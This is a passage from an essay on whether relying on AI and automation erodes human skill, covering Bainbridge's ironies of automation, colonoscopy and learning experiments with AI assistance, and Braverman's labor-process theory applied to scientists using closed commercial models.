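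A more reliable tool may also give people less reason to keep their skills. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much to involve workers in tasks AI usually does better. As failures become rarer, the firm needs human skill less often and workers have fewer failures to learn from. *The Institutional Window* uses the same idea to calculate the share of cases that workers must handle actively to maintain their skill:

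h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the tool's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn by dealing with failures, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. As π approaches zero, h approaches 1, so workers could safely hand over almost nothing to a nearly perfect tool. For radiology, the paper puts h at more than nine cases in ten.

This result assumes that people learn only from failures. Checking correct answers may also teach them something, which would lower the required share. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) holds that people learn to judge an assistant's work by checking it as they use it, but that novices may learn little from errors unless someone explains them. So d could rise with use for people who check and get feedback. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a lasting decline in general reasoning as a hypothesis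 that existing studies do not establish.

If people get worse at checking, they may not realize it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) finds in simulations that checking tends to fade gradually, without a sudden collapse that anyone would notice. Managers may not notice either. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes a firm whose accounts show the wages it saves through AI but not the expertise it loses.

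### Average losses and minimum standards

Even an organization that foresees all this may choose to let its skills decline. Gan and Gan simulate organizations that use an automated checker to find errors and that choose how much their staff keep practicing without it. Each organization bears all the losses from missed errors and expects its skills to decline. The checker works well for a long period, then fails.

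| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, not from measurements. Over a long history that includes the failures, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the worst checker misses 15.0%. During the failures alone, the organization with the best checker misses 41.3%, and the other misses 23.0%. In the model, giving up practice therefore leads to fewer missed errors on average but more during failures.

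Which of these matters more depends largely on L. If an undetected error would only be a nuisance, the average is a reasonable guide. If it could kill people, an organization may want a minimum standard that holds even when the checker is down. Requiring the organization with the best checker to be able to catch at least half of errors during an outage would raise its costs by about 15%. It could also accept more false alarms, since raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the share of errors it catches at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

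Some defenders of offloading also make an exception for high stakes. Andy Masley, whose list of exceptions appears in the blog post *Outsourcing thinking*, thinks it is bad to hand over a problem that is extremely important to get right if you don't fully trust whoever will solve it. In the model, this is a case where L is very large and p is uncertain.

### Two objections

The conditions allow people to rely on tools that no one around them can check, as they constantly do. In the model, d and r are the chances that anyone catches or repairs an error. Airline passengers cannot inspect an engine, and most don't know anyone who can, but specialists do this for them. People can also check a tool's output without understanding the tool. A ship's officer can compare a GPS position with a charted buoy without knowing how satellites work.

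The objection is stronger for tools that nobody anywhere can check. Such a tool could be safe if its error rate were tiny, but someone would have to establish that. Without a proof, this means testing the tool on problems whose right answers people can recognize. So someone must be able to check its work at least during testing, and again whenever the tool or its tasks change substantially. Gan and Gan allow that an organization may need little or no human reserve if it has another adequate check, can safely delay the decision, or can get outside experts in time. These alternatives can replace fallback competence within the organization, but they also require some way to tell that the tool has failed.

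The other objection is that the conditions would have blocked useful tools. Printed logarithm tables were full of errors, and Hewlett-Packard sold thousands of HP-35s before anyone found the fault in how they calculated exponentials. If the conditions had been strict requirements, they might well have kept both tools off the market, and science would have been worse off. This is a good reason to treat the conditions as factors to weigh.

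A fair comparison also has to count the mistakes people make without the tool. Suppose a person working by hand makes errors 10% of the time, and colleagues catch and repair them at the same rates as in the first row of the table. The expected loss would be about 1.88, twice the tool's 0.94, so the tool would be worth using even if it saved no time. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method includes this comparison because it requires error rates for both the person and the machine.

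In practice, people have to decide whether to use a new tool before they know its error rate well. They can start with work in which mistakes do little harm and use the results to estimate p. A student could sensibly have done homework on an early HP-35, while an engineer using one to design a bridge would have needed a second calculation.

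## The view that automation erodes the skills needed when it fails

Decades ago, long before AI research tools, psychologists who study automation warned that relying on a tool makes people worse at catching its errors and at working without it. At the time, machines were taking over the routine running of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft.

The classic statement of this view is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, argues that engineers who automate a process to get rid of the unreliable human operator can end up depending on that operator's skill more than before. She calls this an irony because the result is directly opposite to the one people might expect.

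### How automation weakens the people who supervise it

Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machinery and step in when something unusual happens. These duties are an arbitrary collection, and designers may give little thought to helping the operator do them. Bainbridge adds that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

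One reason is that unused skills fade. When experienced operators move a plant's output to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching the process may have become a beginner again. If the output swings after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged an adjustment. People also tend to take over after something has gone wrong, when running the plant takes more skill than usual.

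Knowledge of how the process works fades too. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject you passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. Operators acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has to act without that preparation.

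People are also bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

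Bainbridge thinks a further difficulty is more serious. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check the computer. Bainbridge calls this checking an impossible task. That goes too far for answers that can be checked quickly, such as eigenvectors, but it is fair for open-ended work such as choosing a model of population growth.

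The loss of skill may not be obvious at first, because an automated plant's first supervisors usually used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The plant may run well for many years while fewer people remain who could take over if the automation failed.

Bainbridge suggests that operators could stay in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impossible, by training on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known faults. Operators get this experience on the job when alarms are frequent, but the employer has to provide it when they are rare. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful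 automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper is an argument based on other people's studies and on observations of industry. It does not measure how quickly operators lose their skills or how many accidents result.

### Why a more reliable tool may be no safer

According to the calculator objection, losing a skill is harmless if the tool that replaces it is reliable. Bainbridge's argument implies that reliability can contribute to the harm, because people who rarely see a tool fail get little practice at handling failures and stop paying attention.

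In the expected-loss model from the previous section, which uses invented numbers, a tool that made errors 5% of the time had an expected loss of 0.94 because careful users caught and repaired most of the errors. Suppose a better tool makes errors only 1% of the time, but its users trust it so much that they no longer catch any. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 100, or 1.00, which is slightly higher than before even though the tool makes one-fifth as many errors.

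But if the error rate fell to 0.1%, the expected loss would be only 0.1, and people would be much better off even though nobody was checking. So the argument shows only that fewer failures do not guarantee less harm, unless failures become so rare or so mild that human backup hardly matters. Pocket calculators have arguably reached that point for most users. If one breaks, its owner can borrow another, and no emergency develops in the meantime.

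### Blaming poor feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a 1989 paper for a Royal Society meeting, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted that automation was causing trouble but disagreed about why. He argued that the machines of the time gave the people in charge too little information about what the machines were doing.

Norman's main example is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it no longer could. By then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman suggests that if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot, the first officer would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction, and someone would have looked into it.

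He also describes an accident in which automation played no part. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod because the captain had become incapacitated, or possibly died. The first officer did not realize this, since the captain rarely answered him anyway. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the planes hit the ground. Norman concludes that people lose track of a situation when the machine or colleague in control does not keep them informed.

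The grounding of the Royal Majesty fits his diagnosis well, because the ship's officers knew how to navigate but missed the GPS receiver's brief warning. Better feedback would probably have prevented the accident without extra training.

This answers only part of Bainbridge's argument, though. She had warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault, and had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Feedback makes failures easier to detect, but a person who has forgotten how to do the work still can't do it after a clear warning. Norman allows that reliance on automation may have degraded pilots' manual skills, and concedes that nobody yet knew how to provide feedback well. In both the engine failure and a fuel leak he describes, the autopilot visibly turned the control wheel, but the pilots did not notice in time. Adding an alarm for every instrument had also created problems.

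### Doubts about training and procedures

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticize the remedies. They argue that since the 1950s human factors engineering, the field that tries to fit people and machines together, has treated people as unreliable machine parts and tried to make them more uniform through training, procedures, design and further automation.

In their view, these remedies are weak because someone has to imagine the work in advance, and real work always turns out differently. They cite evidence that in unusual situations, departing from the written procedure can be safer than following it. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training to fly it, and did not tell them about new software that could push the nose down. Two of the planes crashed. The pilots could not have prepared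 for this because they did not know the software existed.

Bainbridge similarly calls it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker go further and argue that people's ability to improvise is essential even when nothing has failed. They describe a study of anesthetic teams whose new monitoring system did not suit heart surgery. Before every operation, the staff went through an elaborate sequence of plugging, labeling and recalibrating to get a usable display, which they came to call the "normal" screen.

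This example suggests a problem with using a tool's track record to decide whether people can safely lose a skill. The anesthetic system succeeded partly because staff understood the task well enough to work around its faults. A tool with a good record among skilled users may perform worse for users who lack their skill. However, Hollnagel and Dekker argue from selected cases and do not estimate how often improvisation prevents or causes accidents.

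### Stopping and waiting

A pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the plane immediately, but a scientist who finds that an AI tool has botched an analysis can usually put it aside, read about the method, ask a colleague and redo the work the following week. Bainbridge's paper supports this reply. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down a process is simple and cheap, and concludes that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

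The ironies about suddenly taking over from automation matter much less in science, because an analysis rarely depends on split-second timing and a scientist has time to work out what the tool was doing. Rusty skills also matter less to someone who can spend a month refreshing them. Exceptions include cases where an AI system controls equipment during an experiment, or where health officials need results quickly during an epidemic.

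The monitoring problem remains because nobody stops to fix an error they haven't noticed. The half-hour limit is not very relevant, since it applies to continuous watching and a scientist can read a tool's output slowly and take breaks. But people may still pay less attention to a tool that has worked well for a long time, and may be unable to judge work they couldn't have done. Errors may also be harder for a scientist to notice than for a plant operator, because a plant that goes badly wrong usually shows it, while a plausible wrong number can stay in the literature for years.

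The training problem also remains. Extra time helps people who once had the skill or who can learn it before anyone needs the result. It helps a successor much less if they never learned the subject and would need years to do so, especially if the people who could have taught it have retired.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

To test Bainbridge's claim directly in science, researchers would measure the skills of experienced scientists, have some of them rely on AI tools for years, and then test everyone without the tools. None of the studies described here did that. Their subjects were doctors, pupils, programmers and online volunteers, and most of the studies lasted minutes, weeks or months. They can show that people sometimes do worse soon after losing access to AI, but not that experienced scientists lose skill over the long term. One advantage they have over accident reports is that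 hidden failures of the kind Norman describes can't explain the results when people know the tool is off.

The study with the most experienced subjects concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

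The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the drop, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and their reasons for having the examination may have differed. The biggest drops were in the two centers that had started with the highest rates, so part of the decline could be a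 return to normal after an unusually good period. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

Another result is hard to explain by dependence alone. With the AI system switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%, although chance could explain that difference after adjustment. If the doctors had merely come to depend on an effective tool, they should have done at least as well with it as before. Something else, such as the heavier workload or a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

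Appiah's claim that AI raises detection by roughly 20% comes from trials comparing doctors with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that working with AI may already have made these doctors worse without it, in which case the trials exaggerated the benefit. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% when both figures come from the period after its introduction, but not when detection with AI is compared with the period before.

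It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill at all. Three months seems too short a time for people with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. A lapse in attention would still harm patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

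A Norwegian trial gives some support to this interpretation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it, and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment their last phase did not differ significantly from their first. The less experienced doctors thus did better with AI, and neither group was clearly better or worse after its removal than before its introduction.

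The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once people stop using the tool. But their trial could have missed a modest loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden a decline. AI had not measurably helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it much.

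Some doctors answered the Polish study with a version of the calculator objection. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand one part of a task to a dependable tool will give more attention to other parts, as happened with calculators and autopilot. With AI marking possible polyps, a doctor might concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Their position is close to the conditional view. The Polish study did not measure whether doctors improved at anything else, so it can't show whether their attention shifted in this way. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.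 A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

### Experiments that took the AI away

Randomized experiments give better evidence of causation, but they have mostly tested people who were practicing or learning something, so they are more relevant to Bainbridge's worry about successors than to her worry about experts.

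*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans, each lasting about 15 minutes. Participants worked on problems alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem. The table gives the average results for those last three problems, after exclusions.

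| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is the most informative about fractions, because the first excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the unaided group but not weak participants who got their answers from the chatbot. When the researchers used a test taken before the practice to decide whom to exclude, the gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

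People are very unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes. The unaided group had just practiced on 11 or 12 problems, while many in the aided group had asked for the answers. Some in the aided group may also have lost patience when they lost that help, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow with daily use.

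Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the school was in Turkey, and the pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the fall of 2023. One group practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, one with a version designed to protect learning, and one without AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than the group without AI, but 17% worse on a later test without the chatbot. Pupils in the calculator meta-analyses fared better, and those who had learned with calculators generally did about as well as others on tests that barred calculators.

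The guided version gave hints without giving away the answer. Pupils who used it did 127% better in practice but about the same as the unaided group on the test, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports. The tool's design thus made a large difference to whether it did harm, but a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated how much the pupils had learned. The experiment covered new topics in school mathematics and did not test whether adults lose what they already know.

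Working programmers are more like the scientists in question. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. All then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

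Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. General experience did not prevent the AI group from learning less about something new. This matters to scientists, who often have to learn unfamiliar methods in mid-career. However, the quiz covered about half an hour's work and came immediately afterward, so it did not measure skills the programmers already had or what they would remember a year later.

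How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of working. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% for the three that involved the most thinking, such as asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% for the other three. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. In both studies, participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

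Access to AI can improve what people later do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which those who had an assistant while learning scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it. Most of that gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they had to work without it.

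## Labor-process theory on who loses skill and who gains control

Studies that take an AI tool away measure what its users can still do alone. Labor-process theorists, who count a loss of pay or control at work as a harm, are more interested in who has the skill afterward.

The modern debate began with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974). Harry Braverman had been a coppersmith, pipefitter and steel-layout worker before he became a publisher, so he knew several of the trades he wrote about.

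### Separating planning from doing

Braverman started from Karl Marx's idea that an employer who hires someone for a day buys that person's capacity to work, which Marx called labor power, and still has to turn it into actual work. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, describe this gap between capacity and actual work as the reason employers need control. Workers who know more about a job than their manager can decide how to do it and how fast, so a manager who wants them to work faster has a reason to acquire their knowledge.

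Braverman thought the American engineer Frederick Taylor had been unusually frank about how to do this. He drew three principles from Taylor's writings on "scientific management":

- Managers collect the knowledge that workers have built up in their trade and turn it into rules.
- They move the planning into an office of their own, which Braverman calls the separation of conception from execution.
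- They use their monopoly of this knowledge to prescribe each step of the job in advance.

Taylor applied his system to the machinist's trade. Machinists cutting metal on a lathe relied on experience to make choices about twelve variables, such as the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool. Over 26 years Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests. He condensed the results into what he called a slide rule, which gave the best combination of settings, and machinists then had to follow instructions derived from the tests. Unlike an engineer's slide rule, which did arithmetic for the person using it, Taylor's let managers make decisions that machinists used to make.

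Dividing the work also made it cheaper, for a reason Charles Babbage, who designed the calculating engines, had explained in 1832. Suppose a day's work includes one hour that only a machinist paid $40 an hour can do, and seven hours that someone paid $20 an hour could do. Having the machinist do all of it costs $320, but dividing it between the two workers costs $180. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when cheaper men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

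Taylor told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many workmen were intelligent enough to develop a science of their own work but had neither the time nor the money. Braverman took this to show that knowledge of a job ends up with whoever has the time and money to study it.

### Numerical control and the machinist

Braverman's most detailed example of a machine that separates planning from doing is the numerically controlled machine tool. A control unit reads coded instructions, at that time usually from punched paper tape, and moves the cutting tool accordingly. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated one in 1952, in a project funded by the US Air Force. By 1968, no more than 1% of the machine tools in use were numerically controlled, but 20% of new ones were.

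Braverman accepted that numerical control made complicated curves much easier to cut, let a shop keep and reuse its tapes, and kept the machine cutting for more of the time. He objected to what employers did with the machinist's job, which they usually split among three people. A parts programmer studied the engineering drawing and wrote down every tool, speed and depth of cut. A typist punched this onto tape, for little more than half a machinist's pay. An operator then tended the machine. In a University of Michigan survey, companies put the cost of training a conventional operator at about 12 times that of training an operator for numerical control. Braverman translated this into four years of training for the conventional operator and four months for the other.

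He argues that the technology did not require this split. Machinists already understood metal cutting, which is most of what a programmer needs to know, so they could have both written the programs and run the machines. In his account, employers divided the job because three lower-paid workers cost less than one craftsman, and engineers designed the equipment with that in mind. His evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. He quotes a government journal as saying that skilled machinists often filled the programming jobs, and replies that employers were increasingly giving them to graduates of two-year colleges.

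This example is a problem for the calculator objection even if the tool meets all three conditions for a harmless loss. Suppose a shop verifies every tape on a trial piece, detects failures by measuring the finished parts, and keeps fallback competence by employing programmers who can correct a bad tape. The machinist has still lost a well-paid trade. Defenders could reply that cheaper parts benefit everyone else. That may be true, but they would then be arguing that the gains outweigh the harm, whereas the objection is that there was no serious harm.

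The split may also make errors harder to catch. According to Braverman, the programmer learned only "the shadow of the process" and did not need to know how to cut metal. The operator could see the metal but lacked the training to judge the plan. If a cut went wrong in an unforeseen way, neither might understand why.

### The evidence that skill has risen

Critics of Braverman reply that work as a whole has become more skilled, a change known as upskilling. *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (Adler, 2004) gives figures for the United States, and the table shows each group's share of all jobs. Adler estimated the 2000 figures from newer census categories, and the columns for 1900 and 2000 do not add up to exactly 100%.

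| Occupation | 1900 | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 4% | 14% | 16% |
| Managers, administrators, proprietors | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Clerical | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Sales | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Service | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Craftsmen and foremen | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| Machine operatives and non-farm laborers | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Farmers and farm laborers | 38% | 3% | 4% |

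The share of workers in professional and technical jobs quadrupled over the twentieth century, while the share working as operatives and non-farm laborers fell by more than half. The proportion of American 17-year-olds who had finished high school also rose, from 6% in 1900 to more than 80% by the century's end.

Adler adds that researchers who measured skill independently of job titles, for example with the government's dictionary of occupations, never found overall deskilling. Citing a 1988 review by the sociologist Kenneth Spenner, he says they almost all concluded that skill had risen modestly. An earlier review, *Deciphering Prometheus* (Spenner, 1983), was more cautious. It reported that studies of the whole economy suggested little net change in recent years, while case studies of particular industries found larger movements both up and down. Both findings can be true, because losses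 in one trade can cancel out gains in another.

Other critics objected to how Braverman's followers gathered evidence. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, used the computerization of office work to illustrate weaknesses in their methods. *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988) criticizes case studies of clerks for overlooking the variety of jobs within an occupation and changes in its boundaries. For example, if a firm retitles its most expert clerks as administrators, the average skill of its clerks falls even though nobody has lost any skill.

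### Braverman's answers to the statistics

Braverman anticipated much of this in his chapter "A Final Note on Skill". His main answer is that an average can hide what happens to most people. He compares anyone who relies on the average to a statistician who has one foot in a fire and the other in ice water and is, on average, comfortable. If engineers learn more while machine operators learn less, average skill may rise, but the operators gain nothing from it.

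The average skill level of jobs can rise even when no job becomes more skilled. A workshop might have five laborers whose jobs need a skill level of 1 and five machinists whose jobs need a level of 5, for an average of 3. If the owner buys machines that replace the laborers and reduce the machinists' jobs to level 4, the average rises to 4, although half the jobs are gone and the rest need less skill.

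He also distrusted the census categories. In the 1930s a census official, Alba Edwards, divided manual workers outside the crafts into laborers, called unskilled, and machine operatives, called semi-skilled. Edwards based the division on whether a job involved machinery, without studying how hard the jobs were to learn. A truck driver therefore counted as more skilled than someone who drove a team of horses. Yet workers could learn the simplest semi-skilled jobs in a day, according to the Department of Labor's handbook. Farmhands ranked at the bottom, although many could plow, mend fences and care for animals, so the census counted their move to factories as a rise in skill.

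Braverman gave other reasons for the growth of schooling. Depression-era laws kept young people out of the job market, the government paid for veterans to study, and employers began to ask for diplomas because so many applicants had them. He cited Ivar Berg's research on 125 branches of a New York bank, where branches with better-educated tellers tended to perform worse.

These answers weaken the case for upskilling but do not defeat it. The farmhand argument matters because farm work shrank more than any other category in Adler's table. However, the fall from 26% to 12% combines operatives with laborers, so it does not depend on where Edwards drew the line between them. Most of that fall came after 1970, so Braverman could not have known about it. Adler also points out that employers continued to pay more for educated workers even as the number of such workers grew, which would be odd if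 employers used diplomas only to screen applicants.

### Polarization and the retreat from a general law

Braverman suggested that scientific knowledge was becoming polarized, with a few people having much more of it and most having less. Economists later used "polarization" to mean growth in high-skill and low-skill work at the expense of the middle. In a 2003 paper, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and help people who solve unfamiliar problems. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* gives the example of airport kiosks that took over the moderately skilled job of issuing boarding passes from desk agents. In 2007 Maarten Goos and Alan Manning reported that employment in Britain's best-paid and worst-paid jobs had grown since the 1970s, while employment in the jobs between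 them had declined.

The economists and Braverman would both expect machinists to lose work. The economists would explain this mainly by which tasks a computer can do, while Braverman would add that it depends on which arrangement gives employers cheaper labor and more control. The economists' explanation is easier to test, but it is an uncertain guide to AI research tools, because language models can write code or suggest a hypothesis without anyone first reducing the task to explicit rules. A scientist therefore can't assume that non-routine work is safe.

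Later labor-process theorists doubted that employers always want to deskill their workers. According to Qin and Cheon, Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, which involves close supervision, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some freedom so that they will use their initiative for the firm. Michael Burawoy described machine-shop workers who treated beating their quotas as a game, and so willingly worked hard for their employer.

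By 1999 Chris Smith and Paul Thompson were arguing that labor-process theory did not depend on deskilling. In a passage that Adler quotes, they say only that competition forces employers to keep changing how people work, and that employers and workers struggle over the results. On this contingency view, skills may rise or fall depending on circumstances.

The contingency view fits the mixed evidence partly because it rules out so little. Adler also doubts that workers won enough of these struggles to explain a century of rising skill, and thinks industry must have needed more skilled people. He had argued in *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (Adler, 1990) that Marx may have expected skill to rise in the long run, with deskilling as a local and temporary setback. Jaros argues in *Skill Dynamics, Global Capitalism, and Labour Process Theories of Work* that labor-process theory still needs an account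 of overall skill trends.

### When a skill moves to someone else

Neither side's statistics can show whether a particular skill has survived. If a country trains more lawyers and software engineers, its average skill may rise while the number of people who can spot a bad machining plan falls to zero. So if the worry is that scientists will lose the ability to check statistical analyses, a defender of AI research tools has to show that enough people can still check them, not just that scientists are better educated than ever.

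Numerical control also shows that one group can lose a skill without the skill disappearing altogether. The third condition for a harmless loss requires only that some person or group has fallback competence. Labor-process theorists would ask who has it, because those people can decide whom to help and what to charge. For example, a factory owner whose planning office can produce the instructions has less to fear from a machinists' strike.

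When individual workers lose knowledge, someone else does not necessarily gain a monopoly on it. Adler argues that Taylor's system had benefits for workers as well as drawbacks. Higher productivity made higher wages possible, and foremen lost some of their power to act arbitrarily. Once managers had put work standards in writing, workers could cite them in negotiations.

Calculators are an even clearer case of shared knowledge. Hewlett-Packard's engineers knew how the HP-35 worked and most customers did not, but this gave the company little power over them. The method dated from 1624, customers could get the same answers from printed tables, and other companies could make calculators too. Customers could also keep using a calculator they had bought, whatever Hewlett-Packard did next. Losing skill with logarithms was harmless partly because the knowledge behind the tool remained public, which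 the three conditions do not mention.

### Scientists who use closed commercial models

The developer of a closed commercial model lets customers use it but keeps its weights, the numbers it learned in training, private. The developer usually runs the model on its own computers and can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Scientists who have forgotten how to do an analysis without such a model depend on the developer's decisions in a way that the owner of a calculator does not. They may be able to switch to a competitor's model or one that anyone can download, so the degree of dependence varies.

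Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares scientists with craft workers. In his craft model, researchers choose a question, design and carry out the study, interpret the results, and pass on their judgment to students. In his pipeline model, AI agents take over many of these steps while people supervise. Jeannot notes that a few owners control the infrastructure, as a few people once owned the factories. Few universities could pay to train a leading model, which recalls Taylor's point that workers could not afford to study their own work.

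Jeannot also describes something like Taylor's collection of craft knowledge. Researchers who can't use the most advanced systems still publish papers, which the developers can use to improve those systems. He calls this a form of extraction. The worry is reasonable for restricted national platforms, but less so for commercial models that anyone can subscribe to. Jeannot, who works at a French research institute, used one to help draft his essay.

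His broader concern is that the owners of AI infrastructure will influence which questions scientists ask. His main example is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy program that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years and has Nvidia and OpenAI among its partners. He notes that its priorities omit climate science. By his own account, that omission reflects the current administration's policies, and governments steered research through their budgets long before AI. But AI may let researchers on the favored topics work much faster than everyone else, which could make other topics harder to fund and less attractive to study.

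Universities can also use AI to control their own staff. In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on Braverman, Anderson, Ling and Brophy (2026) summarize a commentary by Robert Ovetz, who argues that generative AI and online course systems move control over course design from teachers to managers. This is closer to Braverman's factory than most uses of AI in research are, because the university employs the teachers. In the same issue, Satomi Mikamoto's study of food manufacturing in Japan considers what happens when software takes over production planning. Managers might then lose the planning role that Taylor had given them.

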